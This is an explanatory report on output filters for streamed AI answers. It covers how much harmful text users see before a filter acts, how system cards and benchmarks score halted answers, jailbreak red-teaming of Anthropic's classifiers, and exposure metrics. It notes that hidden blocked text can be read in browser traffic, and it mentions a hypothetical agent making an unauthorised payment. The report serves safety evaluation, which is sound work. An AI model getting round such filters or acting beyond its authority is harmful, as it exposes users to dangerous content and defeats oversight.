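# Testing what users see before an AI output filter acts: the safety of streamed and intermediate outputs

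## How filtered AI systems release their output

Companies that offer AI systems to the public usually run the model, which generates text or video, alongside an output filter, a separate program that can block, cut off or replace what the model produces. Whether a harmful answer reaches users depends partly on how well the filter recognises harm, and partly on how much of the answer the system has already sent when the filter finishes its check. A safety test can easily miss the second factor.

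### Tokens and streaming

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. A token is a unit of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. At each step, the model uses the user's request and every token so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the sequence. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) writes the probability of the next token as $p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the i-th token and $\theta$ stands for the model.

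An answer of several hundred tokens takes seconds to generate. Streaming means sending the prefix, the part generated so far, before the answer is complete. In a sample from OpenAI's developer guide to streaming responses, a joke about atoms arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", each in its own message. Developers who connect their software to OpenAI's models get the whole answer in one piece unless they ask for a stream. By contrast, *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes streaming as the default for nearly every chatbot answer.

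The main reason for streaming output is to reduce waiting time. Researchers often measure this as time to first token, which *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) defines as the interval between sending a prompt and seeing the first token on the screen. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports measurements from automated browsers that opened the same chat window with streaming on and off. The median wait for the first characters was 0.55 to 2.04 seconds with streaming and 1.29 to 3.09 seconds without, depending on the set-up. Streaming did not shorten the longest waits in every condition.

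Providers have commercial reasons to avoid delays of even a second or two. Chen and colleagues studied delays caused by congestion on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. They found that each doubling of the initial wait cut the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points. They also found that visitors liked to watch an answer stream. For repeated prompts, the site randomly chose between streaming a fresh answer and showing a stored one all at once. The same stored text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors had watched it stream and 29% when it appeared all at once.

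If a provider holds an answer back for checking and then shows it all at once, users might therefore both wait longer and think less of the answer. This is an inference, because the stored answers on compar:IA appeared almost immediately and nobody had to wait for a filter. Revealing the checked text gradually might improve users' impression of the answer, but it would not shorten the wait.

### What an output filter does

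Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the models sometimes comply anyway. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) describe the output filter as a second guardrail behind this training. The filter is usually a classifier, often itself a language model, that takes a piece of text and returns a label or a score for harm. Another part of the system has to compare the score with a threshold and then block the text, cut it off or replace it with a refusal. In its moderation guide, for example, OpenAI explains that the model generates as usual and that developers should check the moderation results before showing the output to anyone.

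Many filters were trained on complete texts, and a partial text is harder to judge. For example, a response that introduces bomb-making instructions but stops before the first step contains no instructions yet, even though the continuation is predictable. OpenAI warns developers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate for this reason. The moderation scores it supplies with a generated answer arrive only when the full output is ready, so an application that streams text and relies on those scores receives them after the user has had the whole answer.

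*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes two options for a provider. The provider can hold the response until the check finishes, which delays it, or display tokens before the verdict, which creates an "exposure window" when users may already see unsafe text. In practice, providers have more than these two options.

### Four ways to release an answer

The most cautious system waits until the model has written the whole answer, checks it, and then sends either the answer or a refusal. The recipient sees only what the filter has passed, and the filter has the full context. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated delays by replaying test answers that averaged 160 tokens. Its filter needed 36 milliseconds per check, so a single check at the end added 36 milliseconds. That figure leaves out the wait for the first word, which is the main delay. At 20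 tokens a second, the slowest speed simulated, a recipient would look at an empty screen for eight seconds while the model wrote an answer of average length.

A system can also check and release the answer in chunks. The model writes a sentence or a fixed number of tokens into a hold-back buffer, the filter checks the chunk, and the system sends it if it passes. The recipient again sees only text that has passed, but starts seeing it much sooner. A model writing 20 tokens a second would fill a ten-token chunk, the size used in the SentGuard simulation, in about half a second.

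The rest of the delay depends on whether the model stops for each check. If it does, 16 checks in a row add 576 milliseconds to the answer. If it writes the next chunk while the filter checks the last one, the added delay is 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, according to Yu and colleagues. At 320 tokens a second, the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds because the model finished each chunk slightly faster than the filter could check it.

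When a system releases output in chunks, the filter has to pass or fail the text so far without the context of what follows. If the harm becomes clear only in a later chunk, the system has already released the earlier ones. Longer chunks reduce this problem, but users wait longer for the first text to appear.

In parallel filtering, the system sends each token as the model produces it, without a buffer, while the filter checks the growing text. An alarm ends the stream. The recipient waits no longer than without a filter, but sees everything sent before the alarm, and that text stays on the screen. How much text gets out depends first on how fast the filter is compared with the model. Kavumba and colleagues timed two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model, which took 9.8 and 99.2 milliseconds per token, and a set of filters that took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. When the filter takes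 less time than the model, its verdict arrives before the next token goes out. A filter that took two and a half times as long as the model would let about two more tokens through. Every filter they measured was fast enough on average for both models, though the highest ratio of filter time to model time was 0.969.

That result covers only the time a filter needs to compute a verdict on the text it has been given. The filter may need much more text before its verdict is correct. If it detects harm 40 tokens late, those 40 tokens reach the user however fast it runs. The operator may also call the filter only once every few hundred tokens to save computation.

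Finally, a system can release text first and retract it afterwards. The answer streams to the screen, and if the filter flags it, the service replaces the text with a refusal or an error. This also adds no delay. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, the filter examines only the complete output, so the user may see the entire harmful answer before it disappears. Other services combine retraction with parallel filtering, so that if the filter flags the text midway, the service stops the model and removes what it has written. Retraction cannot undo the user's having already read, copied or taken a screenshot of the text.

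### Intermediate output and the places it can reach

Intermediate output is anything a system produces before its final answer, including the unfinished text of that answer. It also includes reasoning traces, the working text that some models write before they answer, which can contain harmful material even when the answer does not. OpenAI's reasoning tokens are not visible as answer text, according to its help page, but a product that displays a trace needs a filter that covers it. To account for harm in traces, Yu and colleagues labelled both the reasoning and the answers in their test set sentence by sentence.

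A chat service that runs searches may send links to the user's browser before the model starts writing its answer. A filter that then blocks the answer does not remove links that have already arrived.

In video, the intermediate output is a chunk of frames. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a generator that makes a five-second, 81-frame clip in seven chunks and shows each chunk as soon as it has decoded it. Interactive products of this sort can hardly wait for the finished clip, because viewers need to see the scene to steer it. Cao and colleagues treat release as irreversible and judge a defence by the harmful frames it let through before it acted. Some of the harm they consider comes from the order of events, so no single frame would look wrong.

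Where the output ends up also matters. Text in a hold-back buffer is on the provider's servers, and if the filter blocks it there, no user receives it. Once the provider sends the text, it is on the user's device, where the application may or may not display it on the screen. In this report, "release" means the moment output leaves the provider's control and reaches the device or the screen.

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) compared what five chat services displayed in March 2025 with the decrypted traffic that reached the researchers' own browser. One service, Baidu-Chat, sent complete answers to the browser even when the page showed only a word or two of them. Blocked searches left links on the device that the page never displayed. In three other services, part of an answer sometimes appeared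 briefly before an error message replaced it. The filters enforced political censorship, and much of what they removed would count as harmless under an ordinary safety policy, but the order of events would be the same for dangerous text.

A difference between the text that reaches a user's device and the text shown on screen matters most when the user is looking for harmful text, because reading browser traffic takes only modest skill. Most people never look at that traffic, so they are unlikely to come across the hidden text by accident.

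### A worked example

Suppose a model starts writing a 300-token answer in which the first 120 tokens are harmless and, for simplicity, all the rest are harmful. Token 121, where the harm begins, is the onset. The system streams the answer and filters it in parallel. The filter flags the answer after token 200, the model stops, and a refusal replaces the text on the screen.

A final-answer evaluation is a safety test that scores only the text left after the filter has acted. Here that text is the refusal, so the test records a safe outcome, even though 80 harmful tokens (tokens 121 to 200), or about 60 words, had already appeared on the screen.

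The numbers are invented, but 200 tokens is also the default chunk size in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, where the user receives each chunk before it is checked (although the stream there ends in an error rather than a refusal). Starting the harm as late as token 121 may understate how much harmful text users see. In a benchmark of 813 unsafe responses that Kavumba and colleagues used, annotators had placed the start of the harm in the first sentence 91% of the time. Counting every later token as harmful has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues, who labelled harmful responses in finer detail, marked fewer than half of their sentences as harmful.

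The same answer reaches the user quite differently under other release methods. The table uses an assumed speed of 25 tokens a second and leaves out the time the check takes.

| How the system releases the answer | Added wait for first text | Harmful tokens shown | What is left on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the whole answer first | 12 seconds | 0 | A refusal |
| Checks and releases chunks of 200 tokens | 8 seconds | 0 | A refusal |
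| Filters in parallel and stops at token 200 | None | 80 | 200 tokens, 80 of them harmful |
| Filters in parallel, stops at token 200 and retracts | None | 80 | A refusal |
| Streams everything, then checks and retracts | None | 180 | A refusal |

A final-answer evaluation would record the same safe refusal in four of the five rows, although the harmful text shown to users ranges from nothing to 180 tokens. It would mark down only the system that stops at token 200 and leaves the text on the screen. An otherwise identical system that also clears the screen would pass, even though it shows users the same amount of harmful text.

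Users may not read all the text they are shown. At 25 tokens a second, the text appears at almost 19 words a second, far faster than most people read, and the harmful part would have been visible for about three seconds at most. A user who started at the top might still have been reading the harmless opening when the refusal appeared. A slower model would give the reader time to keep up, and a screen recording would capture all 60 words at either speed.

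A tester therefore needs to measure how much harmful output reached the user's device or screen before the filter stopped it, because the refusal left at the end doesn't show this.

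## What safety reports and benchmarks score

AI developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, which accompany a new model and explain how the company tested it. Google calls these model cards. The newest Gemini 4 card in Google DeepMind's online index, *Model cards*, covers Gemini 4 Argon and dates from October 2026.

To measure how much harmful text users saw before a filter acted, a test must run with the filter on and record when it stopped each answer. The main tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ran with the filter off, so they did not measure this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that their employer, Anthropic, had built to stop answers midway. They counted an alarm at any point in the answer as a success, so their score does not measure how much harmful text users saw before the alarm.

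### Testing the model without its filter

OpenAI's main tests use conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. OpenAI built the tests around requests that its existing models handled badly, so the scores do not measure how often ordinary users receive harmful answers. The main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. For GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model, OpenAI had described the measure as a check on the model's output, without mentioning actions.

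OpenAI runs these tests without system-level safeguards, the protections outside the model, because it wants the model's own behaviour to meet the company's standard. Its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse, also leave out the safeguards used in production. In one of these tests, automated attackers adjust their approach in response to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in every allowed attempt. A model with an independent 1% chance of failing each attempt would pass a test of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time.

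A test without an output filter scores the whole answer, so the answer in the earlier worked example would count as unsafe. No answer can be scored as safe because of a late retraction. The test may overstate what users see, because the real product's filter would catch some of the harmful answers. But it doesn't show how fast the filter works, or whether the product holds answers back or streams them.

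Testing a model without its filter can reveal weaknesses that the filter hides. SecureBio, an independent group that assesses biological misuse risks, tested several versions of a later OpenAI model before its release on 17 November 2026. One of its benchmarks asks for help in evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biological filters switched off refused only 2.1% of these requests, while the versions with full production safeguards refused all of them because of system-level blocks. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even with the filters off.

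According to Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), one of the main points of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is that the company adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks fell.

SecureBio's 100% figure counts system blocks as refusals. That makes sense for a refusal test, but the figure does not distinguish a request blocked before the model wrote anything from an answer stopped partway through.

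OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's answers to users under 18 with its protections for teenagers on, including a system-level layer that limits what they see. If that layer hides text only after it has appeared, these scores, like those from a final-answer evaluation, don't account for what users saw before the text was hidden.

OpenAI's tests of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, come closer to measuring what happens before the final response, because they score the agent's actions as well. An agent could make an unauthorised payment and then write a harmless closing message, which would not undo the payment. The same argument applies to harmful text that has already reached a user's screen.

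### Reasoning traces and public benchmarks

OpenAI's definition of the safe completion rate covers responses and actions but does not mention reasoning traces. Elsewhere in the GPT-6 Astra card, the company examines traces mainly to find out whether people or programs monitoring them can detect misbehaviour. It found that the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. That finding does not establish whether the traces would be safe to show to users.

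OpenAI has looked at that second question before. In its December 2024 system card for o1, an early reasoning model, it tested summaries of the reasoning separately from the answers. In its August 2025 model card for gpt-oss, two models anyone can download, it discussed showing raw reasoning to users. The question matters more for downloadable models because whoever runs them decides what appears on screen.

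Outsiders can use public benchmarks, such as AILuminate from the industry group MLCommons and HarmBench, to compare models from different companies. Testers send each model a set of prompts, and judges label the responses. The results describe either a bare model or a product with its filters, depending on which one the testers connect to.

Testers ran into this difficulty with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a prompt that Anthropic's safeguards flagged never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Testers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal and had to decide whether to count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

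Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers could credit Fable 5 with another model's work. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update to the safeguards that cut these switches on biology questions by about 85%. Two biology scores for the same model could therefore differ because one tester ran the benchmark before the update and another after it.

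These safeguards acted on the prompt, so Fable 5 had written nothing that could reach the user. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* states that Anthropic's two later products are the same model, with classifiers added only to Fable. Running the same prompts through both would show how often the classifiers change the result, but not when they act.

### A filter built to stop answers midway

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic used the list to generate many example prompts and answers, then trained one classifier to check what users ask and another to check what the model writes (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

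Anthropic tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without the classifiers. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The share of harmless requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

The classifiers therefore turned about 8,200 of the 10,000 attempts from successes into failures. The amount of harmful text these attempts released would depend on where the system stopped them. The model wrote nothing if the first classifier rejected the prompt, but it might already have written most of the harmful text if the second classifier caught the answer late. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many attempts the system stopped at each stage, or how it scored answers that the system had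 cut off.

People also tried to break the system by hand. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 participants who passed at least one question made more than 300,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got answers to all eight, one by using a single method. A judge model graded whether each answer was detailed enough to count as harmful by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning the judge would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of the submissions.

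### How the successor works

The later system that Cunningham and colleagues describe checks each part of an answer together with the user's request. In an intermediate version, a classifier first reads the request and then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. This made the system harder to break but increased the computation it needed by half.

The final version works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while producing each token). Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second, larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

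To avoid blocking an answer because of one odd token, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on an average of its last 16 scores. If $z_t$ is the probe's raw score at token $t$, the averaged score is

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Averaging reduces false interruptions but can delay an alarm. For example, if the raw score jumped from −5 to +5 when the harm began, and the system raised an alarm once the average exceeded zero, the alarm would come at the ninth harmful token. These scores are invented, and the deployed system's delay would differ because it uses a different running average, in which the influence of older tokens fades gradually.

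The way Anthropic trained the probe also affects when it reacts. Each training example had a single label for the whole exchange, with nothing marking where the harm began. If two answers start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to the points where the probe's score was highest, so it could score the opening as harmless without penalty. But this method doesn't specifically reward the probe for flagging harm when it begins rather than 50 tokens later.

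Once the system raises an alarm, it "blocks all subsequent content", in the paper's words.

### How the successor's tests count a halted answer

To compare versions of the filter, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about these weapons. A judge model graded each complete answer against a list of criteria. An attack counted as successful only if the complete answer was harmful and the filter never raised an alarm. An alarm at the first harmful token was scored the same as one at the last. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this may underestimate the attack success rate.

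The best version of the probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, which counts only the attacks it missed altogether. In the attacks counted as defended, the probe may have raised some alarms before any harmful text appeared and others after most of the answer. If the researchers kept the position of each alarm, they could calculate how much text a streaming product would have released. To calculate how much of that text was harmful, they would also need to label where the harm began.

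The tests with human attackers used a finer scale. Participants tried to obtain answers to eight questions, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that produced harmful answers to more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

This grading could in principle identify a harmful partial answer, because an answer cut off near the end might still meet enough of the criteria. Cunningham and colleagues do not say in the main text whether participants could submit text they received before the filter stopped an answer. A fragment below the threshold would not have counted, even if it contained some useful detail.

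Participants found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, or 0.005 per thousand. On the previous generation, they found 13 in 695,000, or 0.019 per thousand. The final system's lower rate is based on a single case, and its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028 per thousand, above the previous system's rate. The two systems also protected different models, and some of the questions and payments to participants differed between the tests.

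Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its new system adds about 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% for the system announced in 2025. The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. A provider can therefore check answers while the model is writing them without using much more computation or refusing many more requests.

The table compares how these tests treat filters and interrupted answers.

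| Test | Was the filter on? | What was scored? | Were reasoning traces scored? | How was an answer cut off midway counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main GPT-6 Astra tests | No | The response and actions | Not part of the stated measure | Does not apply, because no filter could cut it off |
| SecureBio, refusal test of GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested both ways | Whether the system refused the request | Not part of the stated measure | System-level blocks counted as refusals |
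| Anthropic, 10,000-prompt test (2025) | Tested both ways | Whether the jailbreak succeeded | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cunningham and colleagues, recorded attacks (2026) | Yes | The complete answer, and whether the filter raised an alarm | Not stated | As a successful defence, however late the alarm |

### The case for scoring the final answer

Evaluating only final answers takes little work because a tester needs just one label for each answer and does not have to record when each piece of text arrived. The tester can also rescore stored answers when a better judge becomes available.

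A single score makes systems easier to compare, at least within one round of testing. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, judges and test questions change. If scores also measured what users see before a filter acts, they would depend on further factors, such as the model's speed and how an app displays text. A company may reasonably leave those factors out when it wants to know whether a new model behaves better than the last one.

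The method is also valid when a product checks everything before releasing it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes an image generator in which a monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it. It is therefore correct for a test to record a blocked image as a safe outcome, as it would be for a chatbot that holds back its whole answer until a filter has checked it.

If a product checks and releases text in chunks, the tester has to score every chunk it sent, including any that a refusal later replaced.

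Tests without a filter can also provide strong evidence. If a model writes nothing harmful in response to a set of prompts, a filter's speed does not matter for those answers. The updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra came close to this on one narrow task, refusing every request in SecureBio's test. Such a result does not cover other prompts, and it covers reasoning traces only if the judge reads them.

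Final-answer evaluation fails when a product releases output before the filter has finished, as in the worked example. It can then give companies the wrong incentive. A company's score could stay the same if it switched from holding answers back to retracting them, or if it made its filter react 100 tokens sooner.

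## How to define and calculate exposure

Exposure is the amount of harmful output that a system releases before its filter stops it. Cao and colleagues define exposure for video, which their generator releases in chunks of frames. Their definition leads to a simple formula for text.

### The definition for video

Suppose a generator makes a clip in $N$ chunks, numbered $t = 1$ to $N$. A judge examines the chunks, and the onset $\nu$ is the index of the first harmful one. Some frames in a harmful chunk may be harmless, so $h_t$ is the number of frames in chunk $t$ that the judge flags.

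The stopping time $\tau$ is the number of the chunk at which the filter acts. The system withholds that chunk, so the last one the viewer sees is chunk $\tau - 1$. If the filter never acts, Cao and colleagues set $\tau = N + 1$, which means the viewer sees the whole clip. Exposure $E$ is the number of harmful frames from the onset to the last chunk released:

$$E = \sum_{t=\nu}^{\min(\tau-1,\,N)} h_t$$

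The generator in their experiment makes seven chunks, the first with 9 frames and the others with 12. In an invented example, a clip turns harmful in chunk 3, where the judge flags 10 frames, and every later frame is harmful. If the filter acts at chunk 5, the viewer has already seen the harmful frames in chunks 3 and 4, so exposure is 10 + 12 = 22 frames. If it acts at chunk 3 or earlier, exposure is zero because the viewer has seen no harmful frames. If it never acts, exposure is 10 + (4 × 12) = 58 frames.

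The formula applies to systems that check each chunk before releasing it. If a system releases each chunk before checking it, the viewer also sees chunk $\tau$, and exposure in the example rises from 22 frames to 34. Cao and colleagues found a smaller difference when they tested an image filter both ways. It let through an average of 9.36 harmful frames when it checked after release and 7.27 when it checked before.

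### A version for text

For text, the calculation needs three numbers. The onset $\nu$ is now the position of the first harmful token, $s$ is the number of tokens generated by the time the stop takes effect, and $b$ is the number of those tokens still in the hold-back buffer.

The system has released the first $s - b$ tokens. If every token from the onset is harmful, the user has received harmful tokens $\nu$ to $s - b$, and there are $s - b - \nu + 1$ of them. When the system stops before releasing the onset, this expression is zero or negative, but exposure can't be less than zero. Hence:

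$$E = \max(0,\; s - b - \nu + 1)$$

This is the video formula with each token treated as a chunk. For every token from the onset onward, $h_t$ equals 1, and $\tau = s - b + 1$ is the position of the first token withheld.

In the earlier worked example, the harm began at token 121 and the filter stopped the answer after token 200. The table shows what happens at 25 tokens a second if the system always holds back its most recent tokens.

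| Tokens held back ($b$) | Last token released | Harmful tokens shown | Added wait for first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 80 | None |
| 50 | 150 | 30 | 2 seconds |
| 80 | 120 | 0 | 3.2 seconds |

To prevent all exposure, the buffer must be at least as long as the text between the onset and the stop. A buffer of 79 tokens would have let one harmful token through. The operator has to choose the buffer length in advance, although the length needed varies between answers.

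Two details can distort the result. First, $s$ counts tokens up to the moment the model stops, which may be later than the alarm. If the stop signal takes 0.4 seconds to arrive, a model writing 25 tokens a second adds ten tokens. Second, if the filter never acts, the system releases the rest of its buffer at the end of the answer, so $b$ is zero and $s$ is the full length. A 300-token version of the example would then show 180 harmful tokens, whatever the buffer size.

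The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that everything after the onset is harmful. Cao and colleagues tested this assumption on video. In clips that turned harmful, their automatic judge flagged 91.6% of the chunks from the onset to the end, and counting every frame after the onset would have raised their exposure figures by 15.7%. The error could be much larger for text, because a harmful answer may contain many harmless sentences after the onset. If half the tokens after the onset were harmless, the exposure in the example would fall from 80 tokens to about 40. A tester who has labels for each sentence can count the harmful ones directly.

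### A test of 1,000 prompts

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts to a chatbot that streams its answers and substitutes a refusal for any answer its filter flags. The model starts to write something harmful in 100 cases. The results below are invented.

| What happened | Answers | Harmful tokens shown, on average | Harmful tokens in total | Final-answer evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer was harmless | 900 | 0 | 0 | Safe |
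| The filter stopped it in time | 70 | 0 | 0 | Safe |
| The filter stopped it late | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | Safe |
| The filter missed it | 10 | 300 | 3,000 | Unsafe |

A final-answer evaluation counts only the ten missed answers, so it gives a failure rate of 1%. But 30 users, or 3%, saw harmful text. They saw 4,200 harmful tokens in total, of which 1,200 (29%) came from late stops.

The two methods can also rank products in opposite orders. Suppose a second chatbot's filter catches all 100 harmful answers but stops only ten before users see any harmful text, and the other 90 show 60 harmful tokens each. The chatbot's final-answer score is a perfect 0%, but 9% of its users saw harmful text, for a total of 5,400 tokens.

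In the first chatbot, the missed answers still account for most of the exposure. Catching two of them in time would prevent users from seeing 600 harmful tokens, as many as halving the exposure in all 20 late stops. Facebook (2019) made a similar point about its network. In some cases, posts that nobody ever detected or reported caused more exposure than posts that users saw before the company removed them, although the removed posts received a lot of attention.

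Averages can mislead here. The median exposure among the 100 harmful answers is zero because the filter stopped 70 of them in time. Median detection delay also leaves out answers that never triggered an alarm, since they have no delay to measure. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), for example, computes the median distance from onset to alarm only over the failing responses that triggered an alarm, and reports the detection rate separately. Without the detection rate, a filter could appear fast because it missed all the difficult cases.

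### Detection delay and false interruptions

A filter that stopped every answer at the first token would have no exposure but would be useless. A less obvious way to get a good exposure score is to stop answers well before they turn harmful. *NExT-Guard* (2026) found that two existing filters tended to do this.

Counting the text that a filter withheld does not solve this. *AERIC* (2026) measures how many answer tokens a filter kept from the user compared with letting the model finish. In a 300-token answer with its onset at token 121, stopping just before the onset withholds 180 tokens. Stopping after token 50 withholds 250 and so scores better, although the extra 70 tokens were harmless.

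Cao and colleagues therefore pair exposure with the probability that the filter ever interrupts a harmless stream. They also measure the effect of those interruptions by the fraction of harmless frames that reach the viewer.

Statisticians have long studied the tradeoff between late and false alarms under the name "quickest detection". An observer watches a series of measurements whose statistical behaviour changes at an unknown moment, and tries to detect the change as soon as possible while limiting false alarms. Without that limit, the best rule would be to declare a detection in the first frame, as *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) points out. For an output filter, the measurements could be its scores for successive tokens, and the change would be the onset.

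The best-known method is the cumulative-sum rule, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, trace to the statistician E. S. Page. Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability of observing score $x$ in harmless text and $f_1(x)$ its probability in harmful text. Each new score $X_n$ adds the logarithm of the ratio between them to a running total $W_n$, which can't fall below zero:

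$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \log\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The rule raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $c$. In harmless text the total tends to fall back to zero, so one odd token has little effect. Once the harm begins, the total tends to climb.

In a simple example with invented numbers, a classifier marks 10% of tokens as suspicious in harmless text and 60% in harmful text. Each suspicious token then adds log(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, to the total, and every other token subtracts 0.81. In harmful text, the total rises by an average of 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81, or about 0.75, per token.

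If $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of false alarms per harmless token, the operator can set the threshold at $|\log \alpha|$. When $\alpha$ is small, the average delay is then approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{|\log \alpha|}{D},$$

where $D$ is the average rise per harmful token, here 0.75. One false alarm per 10,000 harmless tokens would interrupt about 3% of harmless 300-token answers, and the delay would be about 12 tokens. Cutting false alarms to a tenth of that rate would lengthen the delay to about 15 tokens. A classifier that separated harmful from harmless text better would have a larger $D$ and a shorter delay at any rate of false alarms.

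Delays are much longer when the signal is weak. Xie and colleagues simulated measurements whose average shifted by only a tenth of their standard deviation after the 500th observation. With a threshold of 2, the cumulative-sum rule took 60 more observations to detect the shift. A threshold of 1 would have been faster but would have triggered a false alarm at observation 112.

Mathematicians have proved that a version of the cumulative-sum rule gives the shortest worst-case delay for a given limit on false alarms. The proof requires independent measurements and known distributions $f_0$ and $f_1$. Neither condition holds for language, because each token depends on those before it and nobody knows the exact distribution of a filter's scores across all the harmful answers a model might write. Cao and colleagues say the guarantee does not carry over to their own filter because its learned score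 only approximates the ratio.

The theory also assumes that the change is permanent, so an alarm always comes eventually. In practice, the answer may end before the alarm, or the harm may stop after one sentence. A stricter threshold can therefore make a filter miss harmful responses that it would otherwise have stopped late. In *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026), reducing the share of harmless responses that one text filter was allowed to flag from 5% to 1% raised its median delay from 7 tokens to 17 and lowered the share of harmful responses it detected from 84.7% to 61.0%.

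In the video experiment, accumulating evidence across chunks clearly helped only when the filter had to stop clips on its own and was allowed to interrupt very few harmless ones. When a second, more accurate model confirmed each alarm, a rule that used only the latest chunk did as well or better. Cao and colleagues explain that harm in their clips usually arrived as a whole scene and persisted, so the first harmful chunk gave the filter enough evidence.

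Many filters use simpler rules with the same trade-off. One option in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* is to wait for $m$ flagged tokens in a row, which puts the alarm at least $m - 1$ tokens after the first flag. Li and colleagues stop an answer once the filter has found $k$ harmful tokens. They suggest a small $k$ for children's services, where missing harmful text matters more, and a more tolerant setting for customer service, where false interruptions annoy people.

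Checking an answer more frequently shortens the delay but gives the filter more chances to be wrong. Yu and colleagues count a harmless response as a false positive if the filter flags it at any check. A filter that wrongly flags harmless text in 0.5% of its checks would interrupt 7.7% of harmless answers if it checked each one 16 times and its errors were independent. The actual figure would probably be lower, because successive checks cover much of the same text and their errors tend to coincide. Even so, a false-positive rate measured on complete answers can badly understate how often a streaming filter interrupts users.

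### How platforms count views of violating content

Social media companies faced a similar measurement problem before chatbot developers did. They remove posts and videos that break their rules, but people may have already seen them.

Google's *Transparency Report* defines YouTube's violative view rate as the estimated share of video views that go to videos breaking the site's rules. YouTube takes a random sample of views and sends the videos to reviewers, so a video with a million views is far more likely to enter the sample than one with ten. YouTube publishes the estimate with a 95% confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes.

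YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* argued that removal time is a poor guide to harm. One video may get 100 views in more than a day online, while another gets thousands in the few hours before its removal. YouTube's violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos violating its policies, was 0.16–0.18% in the last quarter of 2020. Snap reported a rate of about 0.01% for the second half of 2025.

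The closest equivalent for a chatbot is the share of answers that showed users any harmful text, which was 3% in the invented test. Both measures include late removals as well as misses. Meta's *Prevalence* describes the equivalent measure for Facebook and Instagram. When Meta covers a disturbing post with a warning, it still counts the views from before the cover appeared, and the same rule would suit retracted answers.

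Exposure also measures the amount of harmful text within each answer. Meta's reviewers label a whole post as violating even if the sampled view showed only part of it. That is reasonable for a post that appears all at once, but for streamed answers it would treat one harmful token the same as 300. YouTube's rate excludes livestreams, the format most like a streamed answer, unless the creator later makes the recording available on demand.

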